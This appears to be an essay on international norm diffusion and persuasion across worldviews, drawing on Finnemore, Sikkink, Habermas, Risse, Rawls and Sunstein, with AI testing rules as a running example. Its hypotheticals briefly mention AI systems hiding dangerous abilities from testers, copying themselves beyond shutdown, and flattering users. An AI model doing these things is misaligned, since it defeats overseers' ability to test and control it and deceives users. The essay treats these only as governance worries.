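# Can international norms persuade actors who lack a shared worldview?

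## What it means for a norm to persuade

An international norm is a standard of behaviour that a group of states, or of other actors in world politics, considers appropriate for its members. Examples are that armies should not fire on medics, that women should be allowed to vote, and that nobody should use chemical weapons. Many norms started with a few people in a few countries, and scholars call their spread norm diffusion. This spread is puzzling because no world government exists to impose norms, and because their promoters often differ from their audience in values, political systems and beliefs about how the world works. The promoters may persuade others by argument, but a government can also sign up because someone threatened or paid it, or because all its neighbours had signed, and these cases are hard to tell apart from the outside.

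Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point out that every norm looks good to those who promote it, and that racial superiority and imperialism were once norms. They also distinguish norms from behaviour. A state can recognise a norm and still break it. When American officials explained why the United States still needed landmines in South Korea, their explanation was evidence of a norm against landmines, since without one they would have had no need to justify keeping them.

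Persuasion here means a change in what an actor believes or wants that comes from reasons rather than from threats, payments or social pressure. Scholars of norms often use the word more loosely. Finnemore and Sikkink give emotion and empathy a large part in it, and one of their examples is the renaming of "female circumcision." Campaigners won little support under that term, because many people value male circumcision, but they gained support once they spoke of mutilation and of violence against women. The new terms may have given people a reason they had overlooked, which would be persuasion, or they may only have made the practice embarrassing to defend, which would be social pressure.

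*International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks, 2005) argues that only individuals, not states, can be persuaded. Saying that a government was persuaded therefore means that enough of the ministers, officials and legislators who matter changed their minds.

### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the development of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. Norms emerge through norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about how others should behave and an organisation through which to promote them. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince military commanders, who treated captured medical staff as spoils of war, that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. If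 enough states adopt a norm, it cascades, and others quickly adopt it too, many without a domestic movement demanding it. Once the norm is internalised, people stop discussing it, as with women's right to vote, which few governments debate today.

Between emergence and cascade lies a tipping point, which in their account rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Their best case is women's suffrage, for which they draw on a statistical study by Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan. Counting from the Seneca Falls conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, to give women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Landmines went faster. Sixty states backed a ban by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink report 124 ratifications of the Ottawa treaty that December. (The treaty had only just opened for signature,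 so these must be signatures, which cost a government less.)

They present the one-third figure as a tentative rule of thumb, and concede that nobody has explained why norms tip or can predict when one will. The figure also comes only from norms that succeeded, so someone promoting a norm with forty adherents cannot use it to tell whether the rest will follow. Some campaigns never reach a tipping point. Temperance did not, although it had many of the same organisers as the campaigns against slavery and for suffrage.

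In this scheme, persuasion happens mainly during emergence. Finnemore and Sikkink do write of norm leaders who "persuade" others during the cascade, but the motives they list for the followers are legitimacy, conformity and esteem, which fall under social pressure on the stricter definition. In the suffrage figures, more than two-thirds of the countries adopted women's suffrage after the tipping point. Even the early adopters are doubtful cases of persuasion, since before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. If the scheme is right, most governments that now hold a norm may never have needed to be persuaded of it.

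It also matters which states adopt a norm. A "critical state" is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain both produced landmines, so their decisions to support the landmine ban in mid-1997 added much more to it than support from a country with no landmines.

The same goes for AI safety standards. An AI safety standard is a requirement or procedure for testing, reporting on or limiting AI systems to prevent serious harm, such as a rule that a developer must let outsiders test a powerful system before release. The firms that build such systems would have to change how they work, the governments with authority over those firms would have to write and enforce the rule, and other governments would have to decide whether to demand the same of the products they import. If sixty or so governments with no large AI developer in their territory endorsed outside testing,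 about a third of the world's states would have endorsed the norm. But the rule would bind none of the firms that build the most capable systems unless those governments also made testing a condition of sale.

### Four routes to adoption

Researchers have long disagreed about why states comply with norms. Checkel's *Why Comply?* tries to reconcile a rationalist camp, which points to coercion and material incentives, with a constructivist camp, which points to social learning. Goodman and Jinks's *How to Influence States* (2004) lists three mechanisms: coercion, persuasion and acculturation, which is social pressure, or conformity for the sake of standing or belonging. They object that international lawyers consider only coercion and persuasion when thinking about human rights treaties. Their "coercion" includes material rewards as well as punishments, and their *Socializing States* uses the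 broader label "material inducement". It is better to separate threats from rewards, as the model in *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* does, because a government can turn down an offer and be no worse off than before.

Suppose a mid-sized country has two AI developers and no rules for them. Its parliament then passes a law that bars developers from releasing a powerful system until an outside body has tested it. The text of the law is the same whichever route led parliament to pass it.

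Suppose a larger state forced the law through by threatening to cut off the country's supply of advanced chips. An observer would find the threat, or at least suspicious timing, and ministers complaining about the law in private. The testing body would have just enough staff to satisfy the larger state. Once the threat ended, the government would still want what it wanted before, so it would probably repeal the law or quietly stop enforcing it.

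The paper trail looks more like haggling when the outside pressure is a reward. A trading bloc offers easier access to its market, the government asks for more, and the law passes in the week of the deal. The pressure can end because the bloc withdraws the offer or because it grants the access, after which it has less left to offer. Something like this happened on a large scale when the EU and NATO set conditions for membership. *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* (Schimmelfennig 2005) argues that these conditions were necessary for sustained compliance in those countries of Central and Eastern Europe that had violated liberal norms. In this account, compliance depends on what a government gains and loses, abroad and at home, over an extended period, which suggests that a single reward would not secure it for long.

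Social pressure does not require threats or payment. Ministers notice that all the countries they regard as equals have such a law, and that the holdouts are countries they would rather not be associated with. An observer reading the officials' papers would find a lot about who else has signed and very little about whether testing works.

Goodman and Jinks, drawing on a study by Brian Simpson, examine papers of this sort from Britain's handling of the Genocide Convention. British officials did not object to the ban on genocide. They thought a treaty unnecessary and possibly harmful, and they gave way because their position had become embarrassing. In December 1948 Britain's attorney general warned the Foreign Secretary that failing to vote for the text would leave the country in a minority with "the Slav States and South Africa". The pressure to ratify was weaker because the United States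 and others had not ratified, and in 1955 someone at the Foreign Office was still complaining of "solid obstruction of the kind that only the Home Office can produce". So social pressure can operate, and can also fail, even where everyone agrees on the substance. If the imagined country's peers drop their laws or lose interest, it loses its own reason for having one, though habit may keep the law in place for a while.

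Persuasion would leave different evidence in government files. Officials would study test results, argue with foreign experts and conclude that developers should not assess their own work. They would argue the merits in papers not meant for publication, drop objections once someone answered them, and enforce the law even when enforcement was expensive and no foreigner was watching. The law would remain in force if outside pressure ended, because it did not depend on that pressure.

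These forecasts about withdrawal follow from the definitions, not from evidence, and Goodman and Jinks dispute the most natural of them, that persuasion lasts best. They hold that coercion and persuasion both have trouble sustaining change without some acculturation, whereas acculturation is slow but likely to endure. Their support for this is thin. They cite older sociological work on cultural persistence but do not compare cases in which each kind of pressure actually stops. Their claim is still plausible, because persuaded ministers can lose elections to successors who have not read the test results.

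### What can become of the norm

Governments that come to a norm in the same way can still respond to it differently. In full adoption, law and practice both change as the norm's promoters intended. In localisation, local actors rework the norm to fit local beliefs and practices. Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* describes this process in Southeast Asia. The imagined country, for example, might give the testing to a state ministry because its citizens trust ministries more than private auditors. Decoupling is formal adoption without the practice, as when the law is in force but the testing body has no staff. Rejection is refusal, whether open or silent. Risse's *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* describes adoption, appropriation and resistance, which cover all of these responses except decoupling.

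Goodman and Jinks note that states often ratify human rights treaties and write liberal constitutions without much change in how they govern from day to day. They read this as a sign of social pressure, because a government that had accepted the norm would act on it. But a government that is under threat or has taken a payment has just as good a motive to fake compliance, so the gap between promise and practice does not distinguish social pressure from coercion or reward. It does not rule out persuasion either, because a convinced government may lack the money or engineers to comply. The model in *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* includes capacity-building as a separate mechanism.

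Decoupling is not always permanent. Campaigners at home can cite an empty law, and voters and foreign governments can hold ministers to its promise. Other states also learn that signing requires little of a government and start to ask for more before they give any credit, so a government that wants the same applause has to do more. Goodman and Jinks see these as reasons for patience, and allow twenty to forty years for a durable human rights culture to develop. That may be too slow for a rule about a fast-moving technology.

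Localisation and decoupling can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. Testing by a ministry might be a sincere adaptation or a way to make sure that nothing ever fails. To tell which, outsiders would have to know whether the ministry has ever stopped a release, which they can't learn from the text of the law.

### Three senses of a shared worldview

A "shared worldview" combines three things, and two actors may have some of them without the others. They may share values, meaning that they call the same outcomes good and bad. They may share beliefs about cause and effect. They may also share reference points, meaning a treaty, principle, finding or audience that both accept as an authority on their claims despite their other differences. Finnemore and Sikkink do not draw these distinctions, but their material suggests that the prospects for persuasion depend on which of the three is missing.

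When actors differ only in their causal beliefs, evidence can persuade them. Norms against smoking gained force when it became widely known that second-hand smoke harms bystanders. Hardly anyone had to acquire a new value, since most people already objected to poisoning bystanders. Similarly, a government might not want AI systems to help anyone build a weapon but doubt that any system can. A convincing demonstration could change its mind.

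Differences of value are harder to resolve than differences about facts. Suppose two governments agree that a system would help citizens organise protests out of sight of the police, but one sees this as a danger and the other as a benefit. No test result will settle their disagreement, and persuasion would have to change what a government wants. Finnemore and Sikkink regard this kind of change as central to the politics of norms and admit that "we have no good way of treating it theoretically". Promoters of norms often avoid this problem by appealing to a value that the audience already holds. The political scientists Keck and Sikkink argue that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people spread well across cultures, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short.

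People who agree on a goal can still fail to persuade each other if they lack a shared reference point. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because nobody could quantify many of the projects' costs and benefits, so the projects failed the economists' test of good economics. Two governments might both fear dangerous AI and believe in testing, yet make no progress because neither trusts the other's laboratories. Conversely, lawyers for states with little else in common can argue about whether an act breaks a treaty that both have signed, and can use precedent to judge the argument, although winning it settles what the treaty requires and not whether either side thinks it right. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas's "lifeworld", the background of meanings and assumptions that speakers take for granted when they argue, covers all three senses, and a theory that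 starts from it may make persuasion look harder than it is when only one of them is missing.

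## Why persuasion is thought to need common ground

Habermas's argument starts from ordinary conversation. Suppose a diplomat tells a colleague from another country that she should let foreign inspectors watch her country's AI safety tests, because developers who test their own systems miss faults. She can doubt that developers miss faults, that it is right for foreigners to watch, or that he is sincere, since he may want a look at her country's technology. Habermas calls truth, rightness and sincerity "validity claims". A speaker makes all three with almost any statement, usually without noticing. The political scientist Thomas Risse, who brought this theory to English-speaking scholars of international relations in *Let's Argue!* (2000), notes that argument can test sincerity only up to a point. Listeners can compare a speaker's words with his deeds, but in the end they have to trust him.

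To answer any of these doubts, the diplomat has to point to something else, such as an accident record, a treaty or his own country's behaviour last year. If his colleague doubts that too, he has to point to something further. In Habermas's account, this stops at the lifeworld, the background that both of them take for granted. Once somebody says any part of this background aloud, others can dispute it like any other claim, but people cannot dispute all of it at once because they would have nothing left to argue from.

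Habermas adds two more conditions. The speakers must be able to see things from each other's point of view, and they must treat each other as equals, excluding nobody and using no force. He claims that people who argue in earnest have to proceed as if only the better argument counted, even if real conversations do not meet these conditions. He also claims that they all know the argument is over once someone uses weapons or money to extract agreement.

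Applied to diplomacy, the case against persuasion runs roughly like this:

1. To persuade someone is to give her a reason that she comes to accept.
2. She can accept a reason only by measuring it against things she already takes for granted.
3. So the speaker needs a reason that rests on things both of them take for granted.
4. Diplomats from different cultures have no such things in common.
5. Therefore they cannot persuade each other.

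Otto Keck, a German political scientist, argued in 1995 that diplomats come from such different lifeworlds that they lack the joint system of norms on which argument must rely. *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations* (Ulbert, Risse and Müller 2004) summarises his claim this way. Keck was responding to a debate that Harald Müller had opened the year before in a German journal, the *Zeitschrift für Internationale Beziehungen*, by complaining that game theorists had no place for language. *Intersubjektivität und internationale Politik* (Eberl, Herborth and Steenbock 2005) lists the lack of a shared lifeworld as one of three objections to Müller's side. The other two were that a moral ideal cannot also describe what people do, and that strategic calculation dominates world politics anyway.

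Keck thought that diplomats learn from each other, but he didn't think Habermas's theory was needed to explain it. He proposed games in which the players start with incompatible ideas of their situation and choose whether to ask a question, drop a hint or conceal something. Players can discover new options and may even come to want something different.

The argument has a gap even before it reaches Keck's premise. The reason has to rest on what the *listener* takes for granted, so the speaker has to know those assumptions, which is difficult enough, but need not share them. An atheist can point out to a bishop that the bishop's own scripture forbids something, and the bishop may change his mind. The speaker does lose some trust this way, since the bishop may wonder why a man who rejects scripture is so keen to quote it.

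### A thinner background

Risse accepts that persuasion needs a common lifeworld but argues that world politics has one. He points out that Habermas never says how much of it people must share. The amount they do share varies by region and subject. Members of the European Union argue within a dense set of common rules. Trade, human rights and the environment have treaties and organisations that supply terms and precedents even to governments that agree on little else. Risse counts even anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, as a thin common lifeworld, because all diplomats know that they work in it. He admits, though, that a shared belief in a dog-eat-dog world does little for reasonable dialogue.

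Negotiators without an institution to rely on can build some common ground themselves. Müller observed that they often begin by telling stories about shared experience. According to Risse, the two sides exchanged memories of the Second World War in almost all the East–West negotiations of the Cold War. Risse thinks this helped each side decide whether to believe what the other said.

 

Institutions would have to do a great deal for this reply to hold. Habermas's lifeworld works because nobody has to think about it, but negotiators fight over a treaty for years, everyone remembers who wanted which clause, and lawyers go on disputing the wording. Like a lifeworld, a treaty gives people something to cite, but it doesn't give them a shared understanding of how to read it. Ulbert and colleagues themselves speak of diplomats finding a substitute for a lifeworld. They infer that it exists from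 how often diplomats exchange arguments, though only the negotiating records can show whether those arguments changed any minds.

Müller, in *Grenzen der Logiken und Logik der Grenzen* (2017), looks for common ground in human nature. He cites experiments by the economist Ernst Fehr and others, in which people dividing money cared about fairness as well as gain, along with research on brains, apes and small children. He concludes that negotiators everywhere expect fairness and reciprocity, and that these expectations, together with loyalty to their own governments, make up the normative frame of the diplomatic lifeworld. But he adds that ideas of what is fair in a given case differ considerably, and that people who feel cheated turn hostile. Two delegations that both care about fairness can therefore still conclude that the other side does not.

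Müller does not expect persuasion in deeper conflicts of value. One of his examples is how much weight to give the individual against the family, clan or nation. Governments have dealt with this conflict by adopting declarations on group rights, such as the right to development, alongside conventions on individual rights. This compromise did not require anyone to change their mind about which rights matter more.

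Habermas wants the discussion open to everyone concerned, but opening it to the whole world can conflict with the need for a shared cultural background. Hanrieder (2008), in *Moralische Argumente in den Internationalen Beziehungen*, takes this point from Nicole Deitelhoff's work on the International Criminal Court. A few like-minded governments could argue about AI tests more easily than the whole United Nations could, but they would leave out many of the governments that need convincing.

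Equality between speakers is also scarce. Risse remarks that in the UN Security Council, Cameroon would probably have to argue much harder than the United States to win support for the same view. He is willing to relax Habermas's condition of equality as long as rank does not determine what counts as a good argument, and he treats a weak state's success against a strong one as a sign that arguing took place. He also expects more arguing where governments are unsure of their own interests. On a new subject such as AI, governments have had less time to settle what they want, which should encourage arguing, but they have also had less time to build institutions in which to argue, which should hinder it.

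### Arguing and bargaining

Scholars in this debate often distinguish arguing from bargaining by the number of parts each has. Bargaining has two, the parties themselves. For example, one government might threaten to stop selling chips to another unless the other opens its laboratories. The second government has to work out whether the threat is credible and how much losing the chips would harm it, but it doesn't have to consider whether the demand is justified. If they compromise, both still want what they wanted before.

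Arguing involves a speaker, a listener and an authority that both accept. For example, one government might tell another that it should open its laboratories because it signed a treaty that promises inspections. The second government then has to compare the demand with the treaty. Any shared reference point can serve as the authority. Ulbert and colleagues also count audiences as authorities. An audience may be the public or just the other delegations in the room whose consent an agreement needs.

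In practice, negotiators mix the two all the time, and counting their arguments is a poor way to learn what moved them. Risse concedes in *Reden ist (immer noch) nicht billig* ("Talk is (still) not cheap", 2017) that one well-placed threat can often achieve more than a hundred clever arguments.

The three-part picture seems to answer Keck, since two governments would need to share only an authority and not a whole way of life. Müller, a co-author of the 2004 paper, later wrote that the picture had never convinced him. He argued that a court is an actor that hears both sides and decides for itself, whereas a treaty is a text whose meaning the two governments citing it must also settle between themselves, so there are still only two parties. He added that bargainers, too, appeal to norms and play to audiences, so the number of parts does not separate arguing from bargaining. Risse accepted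 the criticism about courts and treaties in the same issue of the journal.

This concession is larger than it looks, because two governments may both accept that developers must keep "serious risks" under control and then disagree for decades about which risks are serious. The shared text limits what they can say without embarrassment, but to end the dispute they would also have to accept someone's right to interpret the text. Governments are much less willing to do that than to sign a text.

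### Speakers who only want to win

Schimmelfennig's model of diplomacy does not require open minds. In what he calls rhetorical action, speakers choose whichever reasons help their cause and hope to sway others, with no intention of changing their own views. Hanrieder compares this kind of success to winning in court, where nobody expects the losing lawyer to agree with the verdict. Schimmelfennig's best-known case, from *The Community Trap* (2001), is the European Union's decision to admit the countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Some member states expected to lose from enlargement, but its supporters reminded them that the Community had always presented itself as a home for all of Europe's liberal democracies. The reluctant governments could not openly oppose enlargement without disowning that promise, so they went along, although their interests had not changed.

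In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, Krebs and Jackson (2007) call persuasion theoretically and methodologically problematic, and propose studying rhetoric as a form of coercion instead. In rhetorical coercion, a speaker leaves his opponent with no reply that their audience would accept, and the opponent gives in regardless of what he privately believes. This makes research easier because scholars can study what people said in public and which replies were open to them, without guessing at their convictions.

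Rhetorical coercion still needs common ground, but the speaker must share it with the audience, not the opponent. It can work on an opponent who privately rejects the norm, as long as someone whose approval he needs accepts it. Europe's reluctant governments, for example, had partners who took the promise seriously. Rhetorical coercion puts little pressure on a government whose public cannot punish it and whose allies do not care about the norm.

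One of Risse's two replies to the rhetorical model is that rhetoric depends on persuasion, because at least one person in the audience has to be open to the better argument. If everyone present is a rhetorician, they can argue "until they are all blue in the face" without changing anyone's mind. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, since the audience may already hold the norm. In Schimmelfennig's account of enlargement, the opponents' position became untenable without anyone having to learn anything new.

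Risse's other, more useful reply is that what starts as rhetoric often turns into real reasoning, through a process he calls argumentative entrapment. A government may start giving reasons for purely tactical purposes, but others will answer, and it then has to answer them. If it only repeats itself, it may keep a veto, but it loses its influence on the text. So it has to justify its position more fully and show some willingness to concede a good point. For example, a government that answers a charge of torture by calling the reports false has implied that torture would be wrong. If the reports turn out to be true, it can't easily fall back on saying that torture is fine.

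But a government can be held to the reasons it has given without believing them. If it keeps its word only to avoid looking foolish, it is responding to social pressure. Its officials may come to believe what they have to keep repeating, and their successors may never have known another position, but entrapment requires neither. Ulbert and colleagues began by expecting that people who argue must be seeking the truth. They dropped this expectation because they found no reliable way to establish negotiators' motives, and asked instead under what conditions arguments have effects. This approach still allows them to claim that arguments have influence, but it leaves open how much of that influence is persuasion.

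Entrapment and persuasion may also need different settings. The political theorist Jon Elster argues that publicity has a civilising effect because people cannot publicly defend a rule by saying it will make them rich. They have to claim that it serves the common good, and others can then test that claim. Checkel argues that people are more likely to change their minds in private, where they risk less by exposing their interests to argument. Ulbert and colleagues suspect that both are right, depending on the audience. Judges have a duty to be impartial and make even selfish lawyers argue properly, whereas politicians on television mostly perform for their own supporters. Campaigners may therefore need a public session to get a government on the record, but do better in private when they want to convince its officials.

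Hanrieder (2011), in *The false promise of the better argument*, objects to explaining political change by the force of good arguments. In her view, nobody can observe or know whether persuasion was genuine, so researchers who report that the better argument won must decide for themselves which argument was better, and they will tend to follow their own morals. They might attribute a government's decision to join a human rights treaty to persuasion, but its decision to leave, after just as much debate, to pressure. Formal tests, such as whether a principle could apply to everyone, only hide this preference. Hanrieder fears that moral debate then stops being an open dispute and becomes a technique for getting states to comply with norms that others have already chosen. She would rather scholars studied how people justify themselves in practice than ranked their arguments.

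The charge of bias is fair against any account in which an argument wins because it is better. It is weaker against an account that claims only that reasons changed somebody's mind, since people also change their minds for bad reasons. Nor is what officials thought entirely "unknowable", because historians can learn some of it from private papers, such as those of the British officials who disliked the Genocide Convention. But historians often wait decades for these papers, and officials write down only what they choose to.

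### Disputes about facts

Much of this debate is about moral questions, and persuasion about facts ought to be easier. Risse imagines a slave who convinces his master that the master would be better off freeing him and paying him a wage. This argument can work even if the master has no moral objection to slavery, because it appeals to his self-interest. Bernhard Zangl and Michael Zürn, who tried to mediate in the German debate, concluded that arguing of this kind is entirely compatible with self-interest, because selfish people also want to correct their mistakes. On this view, two governments that share only a wish not to be wrong should still be able to persuade each other about facts.

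Probability theory gives a way to check. Bayes's rule describes how a consistent reasoner revises a belief when evidence arrives. Write the belief as odds, so that a 30% chance becomes 3 to 7. Then ask how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiply:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

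Suppose governments A and B both think there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of AI system can hide dangerous abilities from its testers. A laboratory in A's country then publishes a report that supports this claim. A trusts the laboratory, but B might think the laboratory would have published the same report whatever it found, or might suspect that the report is a pretext for restricting B's industry.

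| Reader of the report | How much likelier the report is if the claim is true | New odds | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which trusts the laboratory | 4 times | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| B, if it thinks the report equally likely either way | 1 time | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| B, if it suspects a pretext | half as likely | 3 to 14 | 18% |

A report in favour of a claim can count against it. B may reason that if the danger were real, A's security services would have kept the finding secret, and that loud publication suggests a political purpose. The two governments' disagreement over how the report came to be written is enough to take them from the same starting point to 63% and 18%. Neither has made an error in logic, and they don't disagree about values in this case.

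Suppose instead that a laboratory both governments trust had run the tests, and that both think its report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Both move to 63% and no gap opens. The gap also disappears if the trusted laboratory checks the disputed report and convinces B that the tests were honest, because B then reads the report as A does. This is one reason to take seriously Ulbert and colleagues' expectation that neutral mediators and respected experts persuade better than interested parties.

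The trusted laboratory helps much less if it only adds its own independent report to the disputed one. With a report that is again four times likelier if the claim is true, A rises from 63% to 87% and the suspicious B from 18% to 46%. Both move in the same direction, but A's odds are still eight times B's. A report a hundred times likelier if the claim is true would bring them close together, with A at 99% and B at 96%.

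Standard theorems show that enough evidence always brings agreement, but they assume that everyone knows how the evidence relates to the truth. The economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz dropped this assumption in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). Their observers watch an endless stream of signals without being certain how reliable the signals are. They eventually learn exactly what share of the signals points each way, but can still disagree about what that share means.

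Two governments, A and B, might see the same endless series of laboratory reports, 80% of which support a claim, and still disagree about it. Both believe that honest laboratories would produce 80% supporting reports if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, and that biased laboratories would produce 80% either way. A puts the chance of bias at 5% and B at 50%. Once the share of supporting reports has settled at 80%, either the claim is true, or it is false and the laboratories are biased. For A, the evidence is therefore twenty times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false (1 ÷ 0.05), and for B only twice as likely (1 ÷ 0.5). If both start at 30% confidence in the claim, A ends at 90% and B at 46%. Further reports would not change this, because 80% would support the claim in either case.

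B's doubts in the example are large, but the economists prove that even tiny doubts about how to read the signals can leave substantial disagreement for ever. Whether this happens depends roughly on how much weight observers give to the possibility that they have misjudged the source badly rather than slightly. The proof concerns ideal reasoners, so it does not show how often governments get stuck in this way. It does suggest that if A and B are stuck, letting inspectors into the laboratories would help more than any number of further reports, as long as both governments believed the inspectors.

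## Agreement without shared reasons

Two governments that never agree on what a set of laboratory reports means may still want the same rule about testing. One wants it because it believes the reports, while the other thinks the reports are exaggerated but wants its own officials to see inside the companies. Both can vote for the rule without settling who is right. Several philosophers and lawyers hold that much of law rests on agreements of this kind. If so, the lack of a shared lifeworld matters less than Keck feared, because parties can accept the same norm for different reasons.

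### The UNESCO inquiry

In 1947 a United Nations commission was drafting what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, asked thinkers in many countries for their views on human rights. It received hundreds of pages, according to its magazine, The UNESCO Courier, and in 1949 it published many of the replies as a book.

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction, and the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor quotes its central passage in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996). Maritain is certain that only his own justification of human rights is firmly founded in truth, but he can still agree on the rights with people who are just as certain of an opposite justification. In the better-known version, which V. Bradley Lewis retells, people can agree on which rights to protect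 "provided no one asks us why".

Maritain gave the example of a Christian and a rationalist who both believe in a democratic charter. They will give incompatible reasons for it and fight about them. Maritain thought it very important which of them was correct, but they could write down common principles and act on them in the meantime. His example explains how people who already believe in a norm can work together, but not how someone who rejects it might come to accept it.

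The inquiry gave rise to a stronger claim, that UNESCO's philosophers had found human rights to be universal. The anthropologist Mark Goodale recounts in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018) that he heard this claim from a political theorist and asked for sources. The theorist gave him one, a book by Mary Ann Glendon, whose main source was UNESCO's own 1949 volume. In the archives, Goodale found replies that UNESCO had left out, polite refusals to take part, and letters that rejected the idea of universal human rights altogether.

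The American Anthropological Association's *1947 Statement on Human Rights* raised doubts publicly at the time, arguing that respect for individuals requires respect for the differences between their cultures, and that nobody is free unless their group is free. The Declaration's drafters also did not get their text by following Maritain. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes his part in the drafting as marginal.

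Goodale's findings weaken Maritain's historical claim more than his philosophical one. Two people who share a norm for different reasons are enough to show that such agreement is possible, but showing that the world's cultures had reached it would have required a fair sample of them. The book was a selection from the letters of those who chose to answer. Even a fair sample of thinkers would have shown little about governments, since a philosopher who endorses a right in a letter does not have to honour it. The Declaration itself is better evidence about governments. In December 1948 forty-eight voted for it, eight abstained and none voted against, which shows that very different governments could accept one text. The vote does not show whether each had its own reason for supporting the rights in the text or just did not want to be seen opposing them.

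### How much the parties must share

In *Political Liberalism*, the American philosopher John Rawls asks how a democracy can last when its citizens hold religions and philosophies that contradict each other. His answer is an overlapping consensus, in which citizens support the same conception of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. Rawls contrasts this with a truce. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought that rulers had a duty to uphold the true faith, so they tolerated each other only where neither could win, and either side would have ended toleration once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, each side would continue to tolerate the other even if it became stronger, because its own faith would require it. Such a consensus is demanding because people have to share principles of justice and a view of one another as free and equal,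 and Rawls had in mind people who live under one constitution.

Taylor applies the idea to world politics. He wants an "unforced consensus" in which civilisations agree on norms of conduct while each justifies them from its own deepest beliefs. He also distinguishes the legal form of rights from the philosophy that Western talk of rights combines with it. The legal form gives the person who holds a right some control over it. If killing me is wrong, others must not kill me, but if I have a *right* to life, I can also help enforce it and, in principle, waive it. The philosophy puts the individual before society and makes political authority depend on consent. Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, attacked both as corrosive of community. Taylor can imagine a society that adopts the legal form without the philosophy, or the philosophy with different laws, though he suspects that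 both would need some changes in the process.

His best-known example is Thai Buddhism. Buddhist reformers in Thailand came to support democracy and human rights for reasons that owed little to Western individualism. They argued that each person has to seek enlightenment for himself, since nobody can do it for him, and that the Buddhist commitment to non-violence also counts against political coercion. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues rely on this example in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They note that Buddhism and Western philosophy disagree about how special human agents are in the cosmos, yet both seem to support the same norms.

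However, the reformers speak for only part of Thai Buddhism, and other Thais have used Buddhism to argue against human rights. The Nation's *Buddhism and human rights* (2012), an opinion piece in a Thai newspaper, complains that whenever outsiders criticise Thailand's record, somebody replies that human rights are a Western concept unsuited to a society with Buddhist codes. This objection was loudest when the UN's human rights office called the country's punishments for insulting the monarchy "neither necessary nor proportionate". So Taylor's example shows some Buddhists agreeing with some Westerners. Reformers inside the tradition had to find the supporting reasons and also win an argument with other Thais.

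The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks for much less agreement than Rawls or Taylor. Writing in 1995, he had in mind judges who must decide cases together despite holding different theories of law. In what he calls an incompletely theorised agreement, people accept a result or a narrow rule without settling the deeper theory. For example, some people may support a law protecting an endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, and others because they hope to find medicines in it. When people can't agree on a principle, Sunstein would have them turn to the particular case, whereas Rawls would have them look for more general principles that every reasonable doctrine can support.

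| Author | What the parties must share | What they may go on disputing |
|---|---|---|
| Maritain | A list of practical principles to act on | Every religious or philosophical justification |
| Rawls | A conception of justice that each accepts on moral grounds | Religion, metaphysics and how to live |
| Taylor | Norms of conduct, accepted without force | The justification, and to some extent the legal form |
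| Sunstein | The result in a case, or a narrow rule | The theory, and often the general principle too |

For Sunstein, a signature can be enough if the government then does what it agreed to do. Taylor needs more than a signature, because a government could sign the same text under threat. Taylor's consensus involves persuasion, but each side may do most of it among its own people and on its own grounds. An outsider could help, as the atheist in the earlier example helps the bishop notice something in his own scripture.

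### One rule and a case it does not cover

Suppose two governments sign an agreement requiring developers to let an outside body test every powerful AI system before release. Government C wants to protect customers, while government L fears that people will lose control of such systems.

A company plans to sell a program that runs its customers' computers without supervision. C worries that the program will empty somebody's bank account, while L worries that it will copy itself onto machines where nobody can switch it off. Both apply the rule, and as long as the cases that come up are like this one, neither has any reason to ask what the other is worried about.

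Then the company builds a stronger version and keeps it in its own laboratory to help design the next one. Since no customer will use it, C sees no release and nothing to test, while L sees the most dangerous use yet. The text doesn't settle the disagreement, because the drafters were thinking of products for sale when they wrote "release". If each government interprets the word in light of its purpose, they will reach opposite answers in good faith.

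Their positions reverse in another case, where the company changes a program already on sale so that it flatters its users. C wants new tests because customers may be harmed, but L sees no new abilities and thinks the testers should spend their time elsewhere.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends incompletely theorised agreements for AI policy but concedes that they can be brittle, because the parties skip the discussion that would have shown where their agreement ends. They may find out only when a new question breaks it. C and L could have worked through hypothetical cases before signing, but then one of them might never have signed.

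Steffek (2005), in *Incomplete agreements and the limits of persuasion in international politics*, uses the negotiation of the 1992 UN climate convention to challenge scholars who expect arguments to work by changing beliefs. He partly agrees with an older view that diplomats contain fundamental disagreements rather than resolve them. He maintains that an argument can have political effects when it forms part of legal reasoning, even if nobody can show that anyone's beliefs changed. The parties may then reach an incomplete agreement, accepting a norm, a rule or a course of action without agreeing on all the principles and values behind it.

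The convention includes the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities", which governments accepted for different reasons. Many poorer countries held that the rich had caused most of the problem and therefore owed more. The United States was willing to lead because it had the money and technology, but it rejected any suggestion of liability. In 1992 this disagreement hardly mattered, since the countries that had emitted most were mostly those that could best afford to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for the industrialised countries.

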